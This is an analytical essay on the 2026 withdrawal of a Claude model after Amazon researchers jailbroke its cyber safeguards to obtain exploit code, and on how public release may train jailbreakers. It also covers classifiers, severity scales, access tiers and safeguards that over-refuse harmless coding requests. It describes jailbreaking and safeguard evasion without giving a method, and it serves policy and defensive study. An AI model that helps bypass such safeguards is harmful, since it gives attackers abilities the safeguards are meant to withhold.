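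In July, Pliny announced that he had a universal jailbreaking method and would withhold it. The claim is unverified. If it is true, withholding the method stops thousands of people from copying it, but developers cannot defend against it unless he tells them privately. The announcement also brings him attention whether or not the method works. He could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the text, a short code that would later prove he had written it by that date without revealing the wording now. To show that the method works, he would have to let an independent tester try it, such as the UK AI Security Institute. The tester could then pass it to every developer whose model it broke.

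## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and had withdrawn it from all users worldwide by Friday evening. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of the model's cyber safeguards, and the US government had responded with an export control, a legal restriction on giving a technology to foreigners.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were released on the same day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive cyber work. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the best human experts. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using that ability, so jailbreaking it was potentially much more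 serious than jailbreaking an ordinary chatbot.

The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether in the United States or abroad, and Tom's Hardware notes that this included Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

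On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US organisations. It had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, probably because the government knew who would be using it.

### The dispute over Amazon's finding

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June Anthropic called the flaws minor, relatively simple and already known. It later tested weaker models and found that several, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tested could write the exploit code, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

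Anthropic ran these tests itself and published few details. It did not report how many attempts each model needed, or whether the testers told the models where to look. Such guidance could matter because a model that can spot a flaw in twenty lines of code may miss it in a program of two million. The tests also covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained with the technique, and others might obtain more. Anthropic says the technique gave no access to abilities unique to Mythos, but it has published no evidence beyond the comparison with weaker models.

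The exploit code is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as minor. Anthropic uses that word for a jailbreak that reaches only tasks the classifiers block as a precaution, but the list of blocked activities it published in July puts exploit development in the high-risk group. The code is not much of a weapon, since Haiku 4.5 can produce an equivalent demonstration, but Fable 5 should still have refused to write it.

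Most of the government's case comes from David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, who posted his account on X the next day. According to The Tribune's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix*, Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had reported the jailbreak. He said the administration then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and "Dario refused." Sacks said the partner and the government considered the jailbreak serious, and he found it hard to see how Anthropic could play down a jailbreak of a model it had promoted as a cyberweapon.

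An unnamed senior official similarly blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). If that is right, the government was reacting to Anthropic's behaviour as well as to the jailbreak. Anthropic's later account of these events does not mention a request to fix the model or a refusal.

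Sacks's point about the cyberweapon holds only if the jailbreak unlocked the abilities that make Mythos dangerous, which Anthropic denied. A better argument for acting quickly is that nobody could be sure on 12 June how much the technique could unlock. Anthropic and the government spent about two weeks reviewing it, and in that time anyone else who discovered it could have tried it on harder targets.

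The problem with this argument is that it applies to almost any new jailbreak. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model that nobody can jailbreak, and expects people to find many minor jailbreaks in its models. If a government withdrew a model whenever somebody reported a jailbreak of uncertain reach, developers could hardly keep any capable model on the market.

The government may also have had reasons unconnected with the jailbreak. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* cites a single unnamed source familiar with the matter, who said the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Semafor could not establish which group it was or how it got in. Still, the suspicion would explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplied only to selected partners.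 It would also explain why the order applied only to foreigners, since an American criminal could have used the jailbreak just as well. But the government may have limited the order to foreigners simply because export law was the quickest tool available. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon at the time over the use of its models in autonomous weapons, though Sacks denied that this played any part.

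Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who reviewed the Amazon report, told The Atlantic that the behaviour it described looked like ordinary defensive work, according to The Coffman Chronicle's *Anthropic and White House Clash Over Fable 5 Restrictions*. More than 100 security executives and experts asked the administration to ease the restrictions, warning that limiting access could weaken American cyber defence. Moussouris's opinion is the better evidence of how serious the jailbreak was, because she had read the report, and the group's warning could be true even of a model with a serious jailbreak.

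Judging from the published evidence, Anthropic was probably right that the finding was narrow. It is much less clear whether Anthropic responded well, because the public has only Sacks's description of what Amodei was asked to do and how he answered.

### The new classifier and its cost

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The company did not publish how many attempts this figure is based on or how much the testers varied their wording.

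The figure also applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. OpenAI's November 2023 update stopped most familiar prompts from working on GPT-3.5, but they worked again once researchers reworded them slightly. A more informative test of the new classifier would measure how often skilled attackers succeed when they know about it and can adapt.

Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. According to Anthropic's summary of their opinion, they agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* reports a July test that found no universal jailbreaks on Fable 5, but this test came after the model's return, so it does not show how the version released in June would have done.

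When a classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 and other models could find the same flaws and write the same exploit code, so someone who repeated the Amazon researchers' requests might get much the same help from Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is correct, the new classifier prevents very little harm. It makes more sense as a condition for getting Fable 5 back on the market, or as insurance against a more dangerous use of the technique.

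Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. It had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. This safety margin, as Anthropic calls it, was much larger than in any earlier launch. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had complained about the restrictions even before the suspension.

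Even a small increase in false alarms can affect many people, because almost all coding requests are harmless. Suppose programmers send a model a million requests a day and 100 use the forbidden technique. A classifier that wrongly flags an extra 0.5 per cent of harmless requests would interrupt about 5,000 of them to stop at most 100 attacks. Those users would still get an answer from Opus 4.8, so they would lose only the difference between the two models' answers. The loss is probably greatest for people who secure software.

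The suspension almost certainly hurt Anthropic much more than the classifier did. Anthropic could not offer its newest public model to anyone for 19 days, and customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer. But most of that harm came from the government's decision, not the technique itself. If the government had accepted a fix within a few days, the jailbreak would have taken some engineering time and lost Anthropic the goodwill of some programmers.

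### Professional testers and the public

The Amazon researchers were professionals, and the published accounts do not suggest that they learned their skills by attacking public chatbots. Amazon was also a Glasswing partner, so it probably could have tested the model even if Anthropic had released it only to vetted users. The case is therefore very weak evidence that public release trains people in jailbreaking.

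Members of the public were attacking Fable 5 at the same time. Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak shortly after the launch, and a dark web user offered one on 10 June. In the published accounts, however, the government acted because of Amazon's private report, evidently giving more weight to a trusted company than to public claims.

The training claim could still matter to a developer in Anthropic's position. If each capable team had a 5 per cent chance per month of finding a jailbreak that alarmed a government, the chance that at least one team would succeed in a given month would be about 40 per cent with ten teams and about 64 per cent with twenty. If public release doubled the number of capable teams, the developer would therefore face a greater risk of suspension, even if none of the new teams meant any harm. It would also receive more warnings, if the teams reported what they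 found and the developer took the reports seriously.

Anthropic has tried to make such reports easier. When Fable 5 returned, the company opened a bounty programme for possible cyber jailbreaks of the model on HackerOne, a platform where outside researchers report security flaws to companies. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

A reporting channel does not help much if the two sides cannot agree on how serious the reported problem is. Gleave complained in August that developers listen to his organisation's findings but dispute their seriousness, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act. If Sacks's account is accurate, a similar dispute took place in June, when Amazon thought the jailbreak was serious, Anthropic did not, and they had no agreed way to settle the question before the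 government stepped in.

### How to rate a jailbreak

Anthropic proposed a common scale as a solution and began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It published an early version, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, in July 2026. In November the Frontier Model Forum, whose six member firms include Amazon and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware found the two strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the Forum's framework.

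| What the scale measures | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Top mark for expert-level output, or for greatly speeding up experts, with severe consequences | Top mark if the model attacks about as well as one without safeguards |
| How many kinds of attack it works for | Zero if it works on only one software flaw | Zero if it works for only one action or target; top mark if it works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
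| How easy it is to use | Higher if the user needs less skill with language models | Zero if an expert has to steer the model throughout |
| How easy it is to find | Zero if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Zero if it takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special equipment |
| Final rating | Five levels: informational, low, medium, high and critical | Low to critical |

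An assessor using Anthropic's jailbreak scale first asks what the jailbreak adds to existing tools. If it adds nothing, the assessor stops scoring and rates it informational, the lowest level. Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

The assessor can then raise the level but not lower it. The assessor might raise it if a single output is dangerous by itself, such as one that reveals a critical and previously unknown flaw in widely used software. The assessor might also raise it if the developer has no quick fix, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another.

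The Forum's version scores each of the four factors from zero to three. The first two measure severity, the last two measure likelihood, and the final rating combines them. The most important factor is again what the jailbreak adds to existing tools, because it limits how high or low the rating can go. The Forum says that a developer should use its ordinary policies and security procedures to deal with a jailbreak that scores zero, and stresses that such a jailbreak is not necessarily harmless.

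If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the report, the Amazon jailbreak that led to Fable 5's 19-day withdrawal would be rated "informational", the lowest rating on Anthropic's scale. If the technique did unlock Mythos's special abilities, as Sacks implied, it would have scored highly on the first measure, though probably low on ease of discovery, because it was not public. The two sides could have used the scale to focus their argument on whether weaker models could do the same things, a question they could test, but they would still have had to run the tests to settle it.

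Anthropic also has an interest in a scale that gives its own case the lowest rating, and it wrote this one after the dispute. That is a reason to have someone other than the developer do the scoring, though it does not make the scale wrong. An assessor who looks only at the examples in a report could easily rate a jailbreak too low, because researchers may stop after the few examples needed to prove that the safeguard failed. A fair assessment would include testing the technique on harder tasks before giving it a zero.

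Both scales measure a jailbreak against existing tools, which is a sensible way for a developer to decide what to fix first. But if four companies' models can all be jailbroken to do the same harmful thing, each jailbreak could score zero because the other three models are available, even though fixing all four would make attacks harder. Simply adding up the ratings therefore would not measure the harm from jailbreaks across the industry.

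The scales resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for two decades to rate software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* singled out Anthropic's proposal as the part of the company's June announcement that security practitioners should watch. But neither scale is ready yet to be used in deciding whether a model stays on the market. The Forum advised against relying on version 1.0 while it collected comments. Kumari reports that it would accept them until 21 December 2026.

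The government has meanwhile developed its own framework for assessing models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic promised, as part of the settlement, to let federal authorities test its most capable models before release. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the government is now asking leading developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Testers might then find a jailbreak like Amazon's early enough for the developer to fix it without withdrawing a model from users. But the White House does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether a jailbreak that the industry rates as informational could stop a release.

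## How the effect should count in release decisions

A developer deciding whether to release a model should count only the attack skill that people would not have gained on other models. It should then compare this added skill with what defenders would learn from the release and could not learn otherwise.

Nobody has measured either quantity. A rough calculation is still useful, because it shows which of the unknowns matter most.

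### A worked estimate

Suppose a release leads 1,000 people to share a jailbreak for the first time. In the 2023 forum data, 28 of 803 accounts (3.5 per cent) went on sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days. At that rate, 35 of the 1,000 would do the same. If half of them would have learned as much on other models, the release accounts for 17.5. If carry-over is 0.4, meaning that four in ten of those can still devise a working jailbreak for the next model, seven remain. If 5 per cent of the seven have harmful aims, the release has added 0.35 skilled attackers, or about one for every three such releases.

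Only the 3.5 per cent comes from data, and it measures persistence, which merely stands in for skill. Every other input is an assumption.

The estimate multiplies its inputs, so the inputs with the widest plausible ranges matter most. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, over ranges that are also assumptions.

| Input | Starting value | Value that lowers the estimate | Value that raises it |
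|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new sharers who persist | 3.5% | 1%, giving 0.10 attackers | 10%, giving 1.0 |
| Share who would have learned elsewhere | 50% | 99%, giving 0.007 | 10%, giving 0.63 |
| Carry-over to the next model | 0.4 | 0.1, giving 0.09 | 0.9, giving 0.79 |
| Share with harmful aims | 5% | 0.5%, giving 0.035 | 20%, giving 1.4 |

The share of users who would have learned jailbreaking elsewhere is the input a developer can judge best. ChatGPT had few rivals in November 2022, so 10 per cent is plausible for its release. For an ordinary chatbot with familiar safeguards, released in late 2026, 99 per cent is plausible. The share who would not have learned elsewhere therefore ranges from 90 per cent down to 1 per cent, a factor of 90, which is the widest range of any input. The share with harmful aims varies by a factor of 40, and a developer has almost no way to measure it.

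The estimate ranges from one attacker for every 20,000 releases, if every input takes its lower-effect value, to 16 attackers for each release, if every input takes its higher-effect value. Nobody should approve or block a release based on an estimate this uncertain.

The table understates how much carry-over matters over several releases, because the estimate stops at the next model. Suppose the same share of the remaining skill carries over to each further release, and an attacker is counted once for every later model they can break. The total is then 0.58 with carry-over of 0.4 and 7.9 with carry-over of 0.9. Raising carry-over from 0.4 to 0.9 therefore roughly doubles the effect on the next model but multiplies the long-run effect by more than 13.

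### Harm per attacker and what defenders gain

The harm an attacker can do depends on the model they can break. Someone who could jailbreak GPT-3.5 got a fake news story or something similar, but could do far more with a model that finds unknown flaws in software. If each attacker can do a hundred times more harm with a later model, then 0.35 attackers do as much harm with it as 35 did with the earlier one. A developer deciding whether to release a model should therefore also consider the models it expects to follow. Even a fairly harmless chatbot can teach users skills that let them do serious harm if a dangerous model with similar safeguards comes out a year later.

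The estimate also leaves out skilled people who mean no harm but publish what they find. By assumption, 6.65 of the seven people who keep their skill have no harmful aims. If two of them post working jailbreaks, thousands of strangers can copy the methods, and that could easily matter more than the 0.35 people who do have harmful aims. The release may have helped if those two report to the developer instead. What hobbyists do with their methods may therefore matter more than how many turn to crime, and a developer can influence it by offering them somewhere to report.

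What defenders learn from a release can help them against every attacker at once. Suppose that 100 skilled attackers with harmful aims already exist, and that the developer learns enough from the release to make each of them 1 per cent less likely to break its next model. That is equivalent to removing one attacker, which is nearly three times what the release added. An improvement of 0.35 per cent would be enough to offset the addition. If only five such attackers existed, the developer would need an improvement of 7 per cent. The developer shouldn't count lessons that it is unlikely to act on.

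### Forms of release compared

| Form of release | Practice | Sharing | Defenders' learning | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free public release | The most people, at almost no cost per attempt | One method works for everyone until the developer blocks it | The developer can study all attempts, including misuse it did not expect | Anyone can use the model, but safeguards refuse some harmless requests |
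| Paid access with identity checks | Fewer casual attempts, and bans that last | People can still post methods, but at more risk to themselves | Fewer attempts to study, but the developer can link them to a person | Some people cannot pay or will not identify themselves |
| Staged release | Starts later, or on a weaker version | Methods from one stage may work on the next | Time to repair weaknesses between stages | A wait for the best version |
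| Vetted access | A small group, many of them already skilled | Mostly private reports | Expert findings, but few surprises | No access, or a more restricted model |
| Open weights | Unlimited, but with little need for jailbreaking | Altered models take the place of prompts | Anyone can study the model, but the developer cannot see misuse or repair copies | Privacy and control, for those with the hardware |

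Identity checks would probably reduce skilled practice by less than they reduce the number of users, because the least committed people leave first. Suppose a fee and an identity check cut the number of new sharers from 1,000 to 300 but raise the proportion who persist from 3.5 to 7 per cent. The number who persist then falls from 35 to 21, or by 40 per cent, while the number of new sharers falls by 70 per cent.

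These checks are useful mainly because they make a ban last. If a developer closes an account after five prohibited requests, someone who needs twenty attempts to find a working jailbreak has to use up four accounts. On a free service that may take only a few new email addresses, but a service with identity checks would require four sets of documents. The fee is a cruder tool because, as Solaiman and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper on access, high costs can deter malicious users, but they also deter honest people without much money.

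A staged release can lower the estimate just by letting time pass. If rival models appear during the delay and the share of users who would have learned elsewhere rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the estimate falls from 0.35 to 0.07, though the total amount of practice hardly changes. This works only for a developer whose rivals go ahead, so if every developer waited for the others, no developer's estimate would fall.

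A developer can also lose control of a staged release. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the service opened.

The estimate is most misleading for open weights. It would be close to zero, since few people would need to jailbreak the model. A developer that ranked forms of release by this number alone would therefore prefer open weights to a free chat service, even for a model with dangerous abilities. Release decisions should consider both the training effect and what people can do without any attack skill.

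### GPT-2's staged release in 2019

The best-known staged release came before anyone was jailbreaking chatbots. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it, but published only the smallest of its four versions. OpenAI feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It published the second version in May, the third in August and the largest in November.

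GPT-2 had no refusal training, so nobody could have learned to jailbreak it, but its release is useful evidence about what a developer gains from a delay. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums known for disinformation and organised hate. The company found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse. These people showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May.

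The researchers thought press attention had started this discussion. If they were right, OpenAI helped interest the people it was worried about by publicly warning of the danger, and another developer could do the same by heavily publicizing its decision to withhold a model. The researchers also acknowledged that a developer learns little about governments and other skilled groups by monitoring forums.

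OpenAI used the delay to let four outside organisations study the larger versions under agreements. Researchers at Cornell University found that readers considered hand-picked fake news articles from the second version credible about 66 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for both of the larger versions. The last stage therefore seemed to add little to this danger, and a developer needs this kind of evidence before it takes the next step.

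In work on detecting machine-written text, a detector trained on text from the largest version of a model also worked well on text from smaller versions, but a detector trained on the smaller versions did worse on the larger ones. Detecting text is a different problem from stopping jailbreaks, but if safeguards behave the same way, a developer that learns from attacks on a weak model will be less prepared for attacks on a stronger one than it expects.

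By the end of the nine-month staged release, students at two universities had independently replicated GPT-2. One decided not to publish his version, while the others published theirs, partly to prove that replication was possible. OpenAI concluded that secrecy was no longer workable because motivated people could replicate the results. The staged release had gained some time for research but could not have kept the model out of circulation permanently.

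### Restricted access to Mythos and Astra

Anthropic was stricter in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave access only to a group of technology companies in Project Glasswing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). This meant the public couldn't practise jailbreaking that model.

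In June, Anthropic released Fable, the public version of Mythos. The release gave ordinary users a much better model, but it also let anyone practise on the safeguards that block public access to Mythos's abilities. A successful jailbreaker would have gained much less if the public model had lacked those abilities.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger programme for security professionals. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes its three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and is open to many security teams and some individual researchers. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on systems and is open only to organisations. Specialized Access is for a few organisations that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applicants jointly with the US government.

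The lowest tier requires an identity check and a paid subscription, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* ("Anthropic expands access to its most powerful models"). Applicants also have to do security work, so the programme is more restrictive than ordinary paid access. It was still expanding at the end of November, when Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified American public-sector teams on Amazon's government cloud, as it announced in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

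Anthropic tested how much each access tier changes what a user can do. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated cyber operations and ran each five times. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the model completed the other four. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The published results do not mention any jailbreak attempts, so they do not show how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

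A person who gets into the Red Team tier under false pretences doesn't need jailbreaking skills. Vetted access therefore gives criminals a reason to steal credentials, as Storm-2139 allegedly did, or to invent a company, and less reason to practise jailbreaking. Whether that is an improvement depends on how well the developer protects its accounts. The programme generally requires customer data to be kept so that Anthropic can look for misuse, but some customers with an exemption can still take part.

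Defenders have gained a great deal from the restricted models. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher, because the count comes from a survey of a limited number of partners. But Punto Informatico reports just over 9,300 patches so far. Vetted access works well for repairing other software in this way, but it gives a developer much less information than public release does about how people attack the model itself.

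OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra in September. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to release the model widely but to offer its most advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers, and then to defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme.

People can still practise jailbreaking on the public version of Astra, but they should succeed less often. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent, so Astra answered about a fifth as many. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so a person who practises persistently may find Astra harder to jailbreak than a new user would.

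### The argument that skill cannot be recalled

Withdrawing a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, does not remove the skills people gained by attacking it. Those who would withhold models for this reason argue that jailbreaking skill accumulates with every release, and that developers should be cautious even with weak models because the people who practise on them will later attack stronger ones. This argument is serious if carry-over is high. With carry-over of 0.9, one release eventually adds 7.9 in the long-run version of the estimate, and few of those attackers appear in any test of the model they practised on.

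The best objection to counting this effect against most releases is that withholding one model would prevent very little. If 99 per cent of the people who persist at jailbreaking would have learned elsewhere, a developer would have to withhold more than 140 models to prevent one skilled attacker with harmful aims. The argument for withholding models is much stronger when applied to the whole industry, but no single developer can make the whole industry withhold them.

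Withholding a model also hinders outside researchers, who need access to find weaknesses that the developer has missed or would prefer not to publicise. Anthropic's tiers are designed for people who defend software. The uses Help Net Security lists for these tiers do not include research on Claude's own safeguards, and independent researchers cannot join the Red Team tier. Someone who wants to test the safeguards has to use the public model, wait for a bounty or be invited.

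A developer that chooses its own testers may also get less criticism than it needs. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that testers might fear losing early access if they published unflattering results. It suggests having a neutral board decide who gets access during a staged release. Such a board would answer much of the objection about researchers, though it would take time to set up and would have to keep dangerous people out as reliably as the developer does. It also could not replace the unexpected discoveries that millions of ordinary users make.

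The case for withholding a model is therefore strongest when it has a new kind of safeguard that people could not practise on elsewhere, and when the same safeguard will soon protect something much more dangerous. Fable came close to meeting both conditions from the start, since its classifiers were already protecting the abilities of Mythos. But in that case, the immediate danger of a successful jailbreak is a better reason for caution than anything the jailbreaker might learn from it.

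### The argument for learning on weak models

Supporters of early release reply that people will attack AI models sooner or later, and that it is better for them to start when a jailbreak can do little harm. Developers can then repair their safeguards before jailbreaks become more dangerous. OpenAI has long made a similar argument.

Releasing weak models first lets attackers, as well as defenders, learn while mistakes do little harm. The argument for doing so works only if defenders keep more of what they learn than attackers do. Suppose a weak model's release makes attackers 20 per cent more effective and safeguards 20 per cent stronger. If three-quarters of the attackers' gain carries over to the next model but only half of the defenders' does, attackers will be 15 per cent more effective against that model and its safeguards only 10 per cent stronger. The release would then have left the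 developer worse off at a time when its models were becoming more dangerous.

The evidence is mixed on whether developers learn faster than attackers. The UK AI Security Institute's timings suggest that at least one developer was doing so, but FAR.AI's results suggest that Google and xAI had learned less or made less use of what they learned. A company with a poor record of fixing known weaknesses has little right to defend a release on the grounds that it learns faster than its attackers.

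The argument will also stop holding as models become more capable. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems is not safe to learn on, and OpenAI's treatment of Astra's cyber functions suggests that the company accepts this. The argument never fitted image generators very well, because a successful jailbreak can do immediate harm. It also doesn't apply to open-weight models, because the developer can't monitor how they are used.

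### The argument that the effect is minor

A developer could accept that public release trains some people and still give the effect little weight. On this view, the danger of a release depends mainly on what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. Suppose again that there are 100 skilled attackers with harmful aims. A safeguard that halves their chance of success reduces the danger as much as removing 50 of them would, and 50 is over 140 times the 0.35 attackers that the release adds. An hour spent improving the safeguard is almost certainly more useful than an hour spent estimating how many people will learn from the release.

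Stronger safeguards usually refuse more honest requests. Anthropic says in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its public models block most cyber work, and that it is still trying to reduce the number of harmless coding requests they block by mistake. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might interrupt work with no obvious connection to security.

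Some of this harm seems avoidable. Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If that is right, more than half of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. Outsiders would need to attack both versions to confirm Anthropic's claim.

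Unnecessary refusals may add to the training effect. A programmer whose ordinary request is refused has good reason to try different wording, and will learn something about the safeguard with each attempt. Nobody has measured how many people start this way. But if honest users make up a large share of the people who practise jailbreaking, a developer could reduce that practice by refusing them less often or by giving professionals verified accounts. Those accounts have to be useful enough to replace the workarounds, though. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards.

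Another problem with treating the effect as minor is that it adds up across releases. If 20 releases a year each add 0.35 skilled attackers, together they add seven. But if all 20 developers had held back, nobody could have learned elsewhere, so the combined effect is twice as large, at 14. An industry body or a government agency would be better placed than any company to track the total, since it could monitor how many people can break each new model.

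Developers' published plans might include such a calculation. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models, and most of what they contain is voluntary.

OpenAI's framework defines the Critical threshold for cybersecurity entirely by what a model can do. A model reaches the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI's explanation of its decision on Astra covers serious cyber harm from malicious users and from a model acting without authorisation. It doesn't discuss what people might learn from attacking Astra and later use against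 another model.

OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks against its new models. This tests whether old techniques still work, but it doesn't address the skill users carry over from earlier models. The training effect played no visible part in this release decision, though one company's account of one release is not enough to establish what the other frameworks contain.

A developer could account for the effect without estimating it precisely. Before a release, it could record whether people can already practise on the same kind of safeguard elsewhere, and whether it expects to rely on that safeguard for a much more dangerous model within the next year or so. For most chatbots, people could already practise elsewhere and the developer would not expect to rely on the safeguard in this way, so it could reasonably ignore the effect. If the release offered new practice on a safeguard the developer expected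 to rely on, it would have good reason to run a bounty for vetted participants first and require identity checks at launch, so that the first people to practise are those most likely to report what they find.
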